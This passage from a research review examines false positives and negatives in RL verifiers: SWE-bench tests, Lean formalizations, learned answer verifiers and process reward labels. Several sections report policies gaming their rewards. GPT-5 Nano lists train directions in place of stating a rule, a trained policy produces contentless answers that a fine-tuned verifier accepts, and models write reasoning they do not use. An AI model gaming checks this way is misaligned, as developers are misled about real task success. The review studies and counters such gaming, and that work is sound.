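Many of these faulty tests are easy to catch. Rajan runs each new test on the known correct fix and discards the test if the fix fails. This would remove the 65 faulty tests, but the sorting function above would still be wrongly rejected, because the developer's own solution passes the test that rejects it. Catching that kind of error takes several correct programs written in different ways. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues added tests to their own tasks, they kept a test only if it accepted the developers' fix and every other passing patch they had not confirmed to be wrong.

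Adding tests can substantially change measured performance. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The researchers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks because, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports, those tests checked for particular behaviour of the reference patch. Without that review, part of the drop would have come from rejecting correct patches.

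Human screening catches many unfair tests but misses others. *RoboBugBench* (2026) reports that 93 annotators reviewed 1,699 tasks to create SWE-bench Verified, flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, and kept 500. OpenAI later chose 138 of those 500 because models solved them inconsistently, and had experienced engineers review each one at least six times. According to Rajan, at least 59.4% of the 138 still had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, since the 138 weren't a random sample.

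The SWE-Gym team also tested whether repairing tasks helps training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty, with three runs on each set. The audited set excluded tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, unless adding the missing requirement to the issue had solved the problem. In one case, adding a sentence raised the base model's passes from 0 to 7 out of 8. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

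Dropping the tasks that the base model never solved did not work as well. Compared with the original set, it raised the score by 1.1 points on the first benchmark and lowered it by 2.1 on the second. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout fails, so the flawed tasks that the model never solved mostly wasted computation. The flawed tasks that it sometimes solved did more harm. They supplied 19.5% of the groups used to update the policy, and a filter based on pass rates keeps them.

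Zhang and colleagues also added tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives (wrong patches that had passed). Held-out scores did not change detectably, much as with MBPP. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so nobody could tell from those scores whether the policy was writing fewer of them. On this evidence, removing false negatives measurably helped training, but it is still unknown whether removing false positives does.

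### A stand-in for the intended rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker that gives the same verdict every time and makes no arithmetic errors, but more tests would not have helped because it tests the wrong property. The task is to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule would be that trains with a red car go east.

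The checker applies the model's rule to the listed trains and tests whether each gets the right direction. An answer that just lists directions, such as "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", passes this check without containing a rule. GPT-5 Nano used such a shortcut in 184 of the 250 tasks in the hardest group. The full GPT-5 used shortcuts in 4 of 1,000 tasks across all difficulty levels, and models without RLVR training used none. Two of the RLVR-trained OLMo models also used none, so this training doesn't always produce the shortcut.

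To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars while leaving their properties alone. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names does not. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renaming check. In the first run, scores from the two checks began to diverge at around step 250, and by step 500 the original checker gave scores about 3.5 points higher out of a possible 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

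Renaming works because names should not matter in this task, but it would not stop every shortcut. An answer that listed each eastbound train's full description instead of its name could still pass without stating the general pattern.

A program written for one problem can be accurate when it tests the property that matters. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to disprove false mathematical claims. For each claim, a small program checks whether the model's proposed counterexample meets the claim's conditions and violates its conclusion. One of the researchers, who had graduate training in the field, reviewed 177 verdicts on trained models' answers and disputed 2 of 101 acceptances and 2 of 76 rejections. Judging verdicts on real answers was also easier than reviewing the programs' code, which relies on simplifications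 that are incomplete in theory.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean is a language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof that a formula holds for every whole number, the formula holds for all of them, whereas a test suite can only check the formula on a sample of numbers.

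Lean's kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or, often, a language model has to translate the original problem into that statement, and Lean doesn't check whether the two mean the same thing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of such statements and found translation errors that lead to both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

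Some statements are vacuous, meaning that nothing can satisfy their assumptions. One problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics collection, concerned the shortest period of a repeating word. An earlier formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. But under the definition it used, 0 was a period of every word, so the assumption could never hold. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a very short proof that didn't solve the problem, which is a false positive.

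Other formal statements are unprovable even though the original problem is sound. For example, (n − 1) + 1 = n is true for every positive integer n. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0, so 0 − 1 equals 0. If the translation omits the requirement that n is positive, the statement also covers n = 0, where the left side is 1, so the formal statement is false. Lean then rejects every attempted proof, including a formal version of a correct argument for the original claim, which is a false negative.

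A statement can also be provable but weaker than intended. Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof of a formal version of Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People noticed only afterward that the formal version was weaker than Erdős's question.

The team's automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 statements, counting different versions of the same collection separately. Most warnings concern hazards such as a possible division by zero, and many may be harmless. The checks proved a defect in 398 cases. Half of those are statements that one collection, ProverBench, declares as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could cite the statement instead of proving it.

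Faulty theorem statements can make models look less or more capable than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two proving models. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. In another collection, ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores.

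The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let some proofs appear successful without passing the normal kernel check, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

Automatic checks can search for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions before training begins, but they can't judge whether a statement matches the intended problem. Language models can help, though they raise many false alarms. On a test set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a mathematician still has to review them.

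Experts can misjudge statements as well. The audit's example of a missing condition is a linear algebra exercise whose formal version doesn't require the space to be finite-dimensional. The paper describes this condition as necessary for the theorem, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions because every subspace of a vector space has a complement. Omitting the condition therefore makes the statement more general, and it is still true.

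## Do learned answer verifiers repair the errors of fixed rules?

Language models can often match answers that fixed rules treat as different, such as 45° and π/4. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and accepted the answer. Learned answer verifiers recover many correct answers that rules reject, but they also accept far more wrong answers than rules do. How often they reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends heavily on whose answers they grade.

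### Building a verifier from a language model

The simplest method is to give an existing model the reference answer, the policy's answer and usually the question, and ask whether the two answers match. Developers can also fine-tune a model for this task, which means training it further on labelled examples.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, collected 191,600 answers by giving 19 language models questions from 24 datasets, with eight styles of prompt, and selected about 37,000 for training. GPT-4o labelled each answer twice, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and those where the two labels disagreed. The team then added variants, such as three to five equivalent forms of a mathematical answer and over 1,000 phrasings of the sentence that states it. They fine-tuned 14 models of different sizes on the resulting 43,204 examples to judge whether answers were correct.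 The larger models judged more than 95% of test answers correctly, even on datasets left out of training.

The xVerify models are discriminative, so they output only a verdict. General-verifier, a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model that several studies use for comparison, is generative and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Reward models such as AceMath-7B-RM output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an answer counts as correct.

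A learned verifier can replace the rule or supplement it. In the usual hybrid design, the rule grades every answer and the learned verifier checks only those the rule rejects, which saves computation. A correct answer then fails only if both verifiers reject it, while a wrong answer passes if either accepts it. The hybrid can therefore correct the rule's false negatives but not its false positives.

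### Rule and model on the same problems

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule with a language model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model did worse on both counts, rejecting 16.2% of correct answers and accepting 33.6% of wrong ones.

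Out of 1,000 rollouts, half of them correct, the rule would accept 448 correct answers and no wrong ones. The model would accept 419 correct answers and 168 wrong ones, a precision of 71%. If a developer combined them, and the model accepted the correct answers that the rule rejects as often as it accepts other correct answers, the hybrid would reject only 8 correct answers instead of the rule's 52. It would still accept the 168 wrong ones.

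The trade-off looks much better in Huang and colleagues' tests on answers from a strong reasoning model. As a verifier, they used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, which they prompted without fine-tuning. On its own, the model had an average recall of only 76%, compared with 93% for Math-Verify. They think small models overthink easy comparisons. Used as a second stage after Math-Verify, the model raised recall to about 96%, with 98% precision. It recovered roughly half of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, so the 84% assumed in the example above was generous.

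### How the test data change the direction of error

Cai and colleagues' model mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. Other learned verifiers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, and the same verifier's main error can change with the data. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct responses on one calibration set and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated reward models' error rates to correct the policy's updates for those errors.

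In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model on 750 responses to Xu and colleagues' 250 problems with awkward answers.

| Score threshold | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 33.5% |
| 5 | 26.2% | 23.9% |
| 7 | 37.6% | 18.1% |

Raising the threshold makes a reward model accept fewer wrong responses but reject more correct ones, so a single error rate is hard to interpret without the threshold. But the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. At a threshold of 7, AceMath rejected about as many correct responses as it did in El Mansouri and colleagues' calibration, but it accepted nine times as many wrong ones.

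The most likely reason is that the wrong responses in the calibration set were artificially corrupted, while Tao and colleagues used mistakes that three language models had actually made. Artificial errors are probably easier to detect. The problems also differed, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation, but a developer who calibrates on corrupted solutions should expect more false positives in training than the calibration suggests.

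The most accurate verifier in Tao and colleagues' test was the rule-based Math-Verify, as configured in the training library Verl. It accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 83.7%. AceMath, a learned verifier, reached 75.6% at its best threshold. General-verifier, also learned, reached 70.9% and rejected half of the correct responses. When the researchers called Math-Verify directly with their own settings, it accepted only 38.6% of the correct responses, so even on problems chosen to defeat rules, changing the configuration helped more than switching to a learned verifier.

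### Hard problems and strong policies

Learned verifiers that work without a reference answer reject correct answers mainly on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions, and ranked the problems by how often the models solved them. The verifiers rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary.

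Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are checking. A verifier that solves the problem incorrectly then rejects a correct answer, which is a false negative. The team had a language model search the verifiers' reasoning for such mistakes, and it found them in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. These mistakes are a major cause of false negatives, but they don't account for most of them.

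Such errors would be costly in training, because the few correct rollouts on hard problems carry the largest advantages.

Wrong answers also become harder to catch as the solving model improves. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as verifier, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If the same holds in training, a verifier's false positive rate will rise as the policy gets better, even if the policy never learns to exploit the verifier.

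In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models from seven families and found that a verifier's errors also depend on which model wrote the solution. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models from their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. A developer choosing a verifier of this kind may therefore do better with one from outside the policy's family.

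Neither study gave its verifiers a reference answer. A verifier that has one doesn't need to solve the problem, which should remove the main cause that Zhou and colleagues identified. It would still need to recognize when two complicated expressions are equal, which also gets harder as the problems get harder.

### Specialised and general verifiers

In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and supplied reference answers. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered the questions, and experts labelled each response. The team then compared specialised verifiers, fine-tuned for this work, with general language models that were only prompted.

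They conclude that specialised verifiers are more accurate, while general models recognise more of the correct answers but are more likely to accept wrong ones. The results in mathematics show this difference less clearly. The table's last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which are consistent with a set of 999 answers, 362 of them correct.

| Verifier | Type | Accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
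|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | specialised, verdict only | 82% | 44% | 4% |
| General-verifier | specialised, writes reasoning | 69% | 12% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | general, verdict only | 78% | 8% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | general, writes reasoning | 85% | 20% | 12% |

The two specialised verifiers err in opposite directions, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't determine which type of error dominates. A general model is the most accurate of the four. Across all subjects, Qwen3-14B and the largest xVerify model effectively tied, at 91.1% and 90.9%.

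The results also depend on how much the verifier may write. When Li and colleagues raised the output limit from 8 tokens to about 4,000, Qwen2.5-7B's recall in mathematics fell from 92% to 48% while its accuracy stayed at 78%, so it must have accepted far fewer wrong answers at the longer limit. These figures call for some caution because the published tables appear to contain at least one error. The smallest and largest xVerify models swap recall figures between the two limits, although a model that writes only a verdict should score about the same under both.

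Recall varies just as much between datasets. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify model recognized between 92% and 99% of correct answers on Huang and colleagues' four mathematics sets, but only 57% on Li and colleagues' mathematics questions. Li and colleagues' questions have more open-ended answers, and the verifier had to find each answer in a full response, which averaged more than 4,500 tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues gave it the extracted answer.

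Li and colleagues recommend using a general model as a first filter and a specialised one as a second, so that an answer has to pass both. This removes false positives but adds false negatives, the opposite of the effect of the hybrid described earlier. With xVerify-8B as the second filter, the pipeline would reject at least 44% of the correct mathematics answers, since xVerify-8B rejects that many by itself.

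### Training with a second verifier

Huang and colleagues then trained policies with several of these verifiers. Each run used GRPO on problems from DeepScaleR and started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no prior reasoning training. The team scored the trained policies on six mathematics benchmarks.

With Math-Verify alone, the average score rose from 41.0 to 55.0. Adding the prompted 1.5-billion-parameter model as a second stage raised it a further 2.3 points, to 57.3, but increased training time by 25.7%. The gap persisted as training went on, so training the rule-only version for longer would not have closed it. The second stage added 5.1 points on AIME 2024, 3.7 on Minerva Math, and between 0.3 and 2.4 on the other four benchmarks. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

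The team then fine-tuned the small verifier used in the second stage. A strong model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, and GPT-4o labeled the answers. The small verifier wrote several judgments of each answer, and the team trained it on the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, about 20,000 in all. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the verifier's average recall from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73%.

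In training, the fine-tuned verifier did worse than the original. To watch for reward hacking, the team computed an oracle reward at each checkpoint by having GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. Near iteration 450, the training reward jumped but the oracle reward did not, and it later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write answers that had no mathematical content but that the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6, barely above the score with the rule alone.

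The rule-first design did not prevent this, because the hybrid passed the empty answers to the model after Math-Verify had correctly rejected them. The problem also did not show up in measurements on fixed data. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 96.8% with the original verifier, compared with 98.3% and 97.3% with the fine-tuned one.

The failure recurred on other data. With problems from Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged around step 400, and the policy averaged 55.5, compared with 58.7 when trained with the rule alone. With science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, ended at 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

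Finally, the team replaced the second stage with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify model. The training and oracle rewards differed by at most 0.004, or about 4 answers in 1,000. The policy scored 21.7 on AIME 2024 at step 550, compared with 20.4 for the best checkpoint with the prompted verifier. Huang and colleagues don't give this run's average over all six benchmarks.

### Why did only one verifier fail?

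Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers over generative ones. A misleading answer can steer the reasoning that a generative verifier writes, but a discriminative verifier writes none. They also suggest that a model trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones learns to ignore irrelevant features of an answer.

They support this with a test of 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer. The weakness is widespread. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports that some verifiers, including commercial models, accept outputs with no content. The table shows the results of the bad-answer test beside those of the training runs on DeepScaleR. Precision and recall are averages over answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and the fourth column averages the results for the six kinds of bad answer that the paper reports in its main text.

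| Second-stage verifier | Writes reasoning | Precision / recall | Bad answers accepted | Best average score | Rewards diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, prompted | yes | 68% / 49% | 18% | 57.3 | no |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | yes | 73% / 62% | 22% | 55.6 | yes |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | yes | 90% / 86% | 14% | 57.0 | no |
| xVerify, 3B | no | 90% / 78% | 0.4% | not reported | no |

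The bad-answer test clearly favours xVerify. A version with only 0.5 billion parameters resisted these answers equally well, so size doesn't explain the result. The training runs are much weaker evidence for the general claim. Three of the four verifiers write reasoning, and the policy exploited only one of those three. General-verifier writes reasoning, is fine-tuned and is no larger than the verifier that failed, yet Huang and colleagues found no reward hacking with it on DeepScaleR, Skywork-OR1 or the science questions. So neither written reasoning nor fine-tuning is enough to cause the collapse.

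Huang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the prompted verifier was not exploited because the policy was too weak. The same starting policy, trained on the same problems, exploited the fine-tuned copy with two very simple kinds of output. In the bad-answer test, the prompted verifier accepted 23.6% of the first kind and 20.8% of the second. The fine-tuned copy accepted 29.5% and 10.6%, so it was more resistant to the second kind.

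Other differences could explain the outcome. The prompted model, at least in the fixed-data tests, was given only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense, while the fine-tuned verifiers received a longer prompt that included the question. The training data also differed. The verifier that failed was trained on one dataset and the answers of one strong model, which would seldom have been empty or meaningless. The xVerify models were trained on 15 models' answers to 17 datasets, and people checked many of the labels.

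Researchers could isolate the effect of writing reasoning by fine-tuning one model twice on the same labels, once with reasoning and once with verdicts alone, and training policies against both. On current evidence, this xVerify model is a reasonable choice for mathematics, but its run ended only about 100 steps after the other one went wrong, so it doesn't show what a much longer run would do. Any learned verifier needs an oracle reward beside it during training, since none of the fixed-data measurements identified the verifier that failed.

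### What better classification buys

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small model that checks only the answers a rule has rejected. In their abstract, they report gains of up to 10%, the best case on their set of awkward problems. Gupta and Joshi put the average gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. They also note that nobody has published TinyV's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts.

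The gain from xVerify is smaller. It classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but according to Gupta and Joshi it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. One reason is that a policy can adapt to a rule, as the policies that learned to box their answers for Math-Verify did. Chen and colleagues' classification test contains answers in many formats from 19 models that had no chance to adapt, so it overstates how often a rule would fail on a policy that has trained with it for a while.

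Another reason is that a false negative does little harm when the rule accepts most of a problem's other correct rollouts, because the update still reinforces correct solutions overall.

Huang and colleagues' runs with general-verifier suggest that a rule's recall, the share of correct answers it recognizes, is only weakly linked to the training gain from adding a learned verifier. Adding general-verifier gained 2.0 points over the rule on DeepScaleR, where the rule's recall is 94%, and 1.9 points on Skywork-OR1, where it is 88%. On the science questions, the rule misses more than half of the correct answers, but the gain was only 3.6 points, or about seven of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. The benchmarks differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the share of correct answers the rule rejected was about nine times as large on the science questions as on DeepScaleR, while the gain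 was less than twice as large.

Tao and colleagues report a larger effect from a design that aims at groups in which the rule rejects every rollout. Their method, HERO, uses the rule to set a range for the reward and AceMath's score to place each rollout within it. If $s$ is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among the rollouts with the same rule verdict, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the rule rejects} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta s & \text{if the rule accepts} \end{cases}$$

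where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the width of the ranges. With both at 0.1, rejected rollouts get between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1. A correct rollout that the rule rejects therefore still scores far below the accepted ones in its group.

HERO's design matters most when the rule rejects every rollout in a group. With the rule alone, every advantage would be zero. Under HERO the rewards differ slightly, and GRPO turns these small differences into full-sized advantages because it divides by the rewards' standard deviation. If AceMath ranks a correct rollout first, the policy learns from a problem that would otherwise have provided no training signal. But the policy learns to imitate whichever wrong solution AceMath scores highest if all the rollouts are wrong.

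On tests with hard-to-verify answers, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with HERO scored 66.3. Training with the rule alone gave 57.1, and training with AceMath alone gave 54.6. Tao and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers because a rule couldn't grade these tests reliably. Some of the 9.2-point gain over the rule may therefore reflect grading errors by that model.

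## How are individual reasoning steps labelled, and why are many labels wrong?

Developers train a process reward model (PRM) on solutions with a label for each step. People can write these labels, but that is slow and expensive, so developers often generate them automatically.

### Right answers by invalid steps

Steps are labelled mainly because an answer check gives full reward to a right answer even when the reasoning is invalid. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts look for the first mistake in 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a mistake on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The share was 18.8% on MATH, and on two sets with olympiad-level problems it was 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). The experts counted a missing justification as a mistake, so a more lenient reader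 would pass some of these solutions. But the share rose with difficulty for every model tested.

Answer rewards still favour valid reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for GRPO with large groups of rollouts. Suppose a share $p$ of rollouts reason validly and reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$, while the others reach it with a lower probability $\beta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

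$$\text{valid: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{invalid: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

With $p$ = 0.5, $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.3, valid rollouts average +0.61 and invalid ones −0.61. But an invalid rollout that happens to reach the right answer gets +0.82, the same as a valid rollout that reaches it. Valid rollouts also average higher only if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail when a model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers, and training then reinforces the habit.

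They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with answer rewards and had a smaller model judge its reasoning. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose throughout training. After 180 steps, the trained model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can't remove these flaws once every rollout in a group passes.

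Wen and colleagues measure the improvement in reasoning with CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets both the reasoning and the answer right. On two recent AIME competitions, a model trained with answer rewards stayed ahead of its base model on this metric up to K = 1,024. The base model caught up when only the answer counted. The gap was less clear on easier benchmarks. The measurement also relies on an 8-billion-parameter judge model whose verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. The team ran the judge several times on each solution and compared three ways of combining the verdicts.

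Models can also write reasoning that they don't use. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with answer rewards made its answers less dependent on its reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. In 17 tasks the reasoning became less sufficient, meaning that a second model's answer from the reasoning alone was less likely to match its answer from the reasoning and the question together. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning.

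Step labels would not solve this, because a model can write valid steps and ignore them. Yu and colleagues instead improved both measures by first training the model on a small set of good reasoning examples, or by adding the two measures to the reward.

### Labels written by people

Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution, with a reference solution available. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and all the others as incorrect. After the researchers removed about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions remained.

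They define a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. In the fraction problem, whose answer is 14, a solver might decide to test every numerator from 1 to 10. Nothing in that step is false, but the solver can't reach 14 without abandoning the plan.

Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a set of step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers knew the final answer but had no worked solution, and they stopped at the first step they marked negative. They marked a step negative if it was wrong, unreasonable or contained a calculation that was hard to verify. A correct step that skips a difficult calculation therefore gets a negative label, which is a false negative if the aim is to label validity.

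The choice of solutions may have added more wrong labels. Lightman and colleagues mostly selected solutions that their current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, because these were the most informative. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer. A labeller who knows the final answer is wrong has to find a mistake somewhere, and may blame a valid step that looks unusual. The team admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, but this threshold doesn't give the dataset's error rate.

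Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence of how often careful people disagree. They recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave each solution to three of them. If the three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and then, if needed, a fifth, seeking three who agreed. They discarded roughly 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. The table shows how often a single annotator's verdict differed from the final label on the solutions they kept, calculated from their agreement statistics.

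| Problems | Solutions finally judged sound | Solutions finally judged flawed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5% | 13% |
| MATH | 3.7% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 6.5% | 19% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.0% | 21% |

The middle column roughly estimates a single expert's false negative rate, meaning how often one expert reports a mistake in a solution that three others accept. The right-hand column also includes experts who noticed that a solution was flawed but chose a different step. Both columns understate the disagreement because they leave out the discarded solutions. These annotators could also consult reference solutions, because even doctoral students had hesitated over olympiad problems.

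### Valid, or likely to succeed?

A step is valid if it is correct and follows from what came before, so its validity depends only on the problem and the text written so far. Whether the solution then reaches the right answer also depends on which model continues it. Given a correct but difficult lemma, a strong model might reach the answer directly, while a weak one might make no further progress.

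In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use "process reward model" (PRM) only for a model that judges validity, and call one that predicts success a value model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that other researchers use "PRM" for both.

Confusing the two leads to errors when step scores are combined. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is valid. If the scores are chances of eventual success, six steps at 50% each would multiply to 1.6%, although the solution still has a 50% chance. Zhang and colleagues found that with labels based on success, choosing solutions by the last step's score alone worked better than using the product or the minimum of all the scores. With labels from people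 or a model judge, the product and the minimum worked better.

A prediction of success is useful, for instance, to a program deciding which of several unfinished solutions to extend. It becomes a labelling error only when developers treat it as a judgement of whether the step is valid.

### Labels from repeated continuations

The most common automatic method is Monte Carlo estimation, popularized by the 2024 dataset Math-Shepherd. It needs only problems with reference answers. A model takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, and a program compares the final answers with the reference. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations. Their "hard" label marks a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, while their "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

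Suppose a valid step on a difficult problem leads to the right answer only 10% of the time. The probability that all eight continuations fail is

$$(1 - 0.1)^8 \approx 0.43$$

so the hard label is wrong 43% of the time, a false negative. Now suppose a step is invalid, but later steps repair the damage 20% of the time. The probability that at least one continuation succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^8 \approx 0.83$$

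so the method marks this invalid step correct 83% of the time, a false positive.

Sampling more continuations makes the valid step less likely to fail but the invalid step more likely to pass. With 32 continuations, the valid step gets a wrong label only 3% of the time, but the invalid step almost always passes. If at least four of eight continuations must succeed, the invalid step passes only 6% of the time, but the valid one fails 99.5% of the time. No threshold or number of continuations can make the valid step more likely to pass than the invalid one, because the invalid one is more likely to lead to a right answer. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to seven successes out of eight, and the lowest worked best.

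The false negatives also accumulate over a solution. In a sound six-step solution, the chance of success might rise from 10% after the first step to 15%, 25%, 40%, 70% and finally 100%. If the labels are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one step is wrongly labelled negative. Zhang and colleagues drop every step after the first negative label, so one wrong label can also remove several valid steps from the training data.

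Errors in the answer check can also make step labels wrong. If the reference answer is incomplete, or the checker can't parse the answer's natural form, it may reject all eight continuations. Sampling more would not help, because the checker would reject those as well.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Across all of PRM800K, people marked 73% of steps correct. If the tested part had a similar mix, labelling every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than Monte Carlo estimation did. Larger models did not help. A 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63% agreement, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 67%. A stronger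 model reaches the right answer from more of the valid steps, so fewer of them are labelled wrong, but it also recovers from more of the invalid steps, which are then labelled correct.

The rate of wrong labels depends on the task. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps in the writing of software tests by comparing each step's success rate with that of the step before it. The researchers manually checked 450 labels and corrected 46, or 10.2%. These solutions averaged only three labelled steps each, which leaves less room for later failures and repairs.

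### What the label source does to the PRM

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench. A PRM has to accept every step of a sound solution and find the first mistake in a flawed one. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so it stays low if either is low. The middle columns give these two rates on OlympiadBench, and the last column gives F1 averaged over the benchmark's four problem sets.

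| Source of labels | Solutions | Sound solutions accepted | First mistake found | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 94% | 7% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, own data | 860,000 | 41% | 13% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, own data | 860,000 | 97% | 25% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 87% | 36% | 56.5 |

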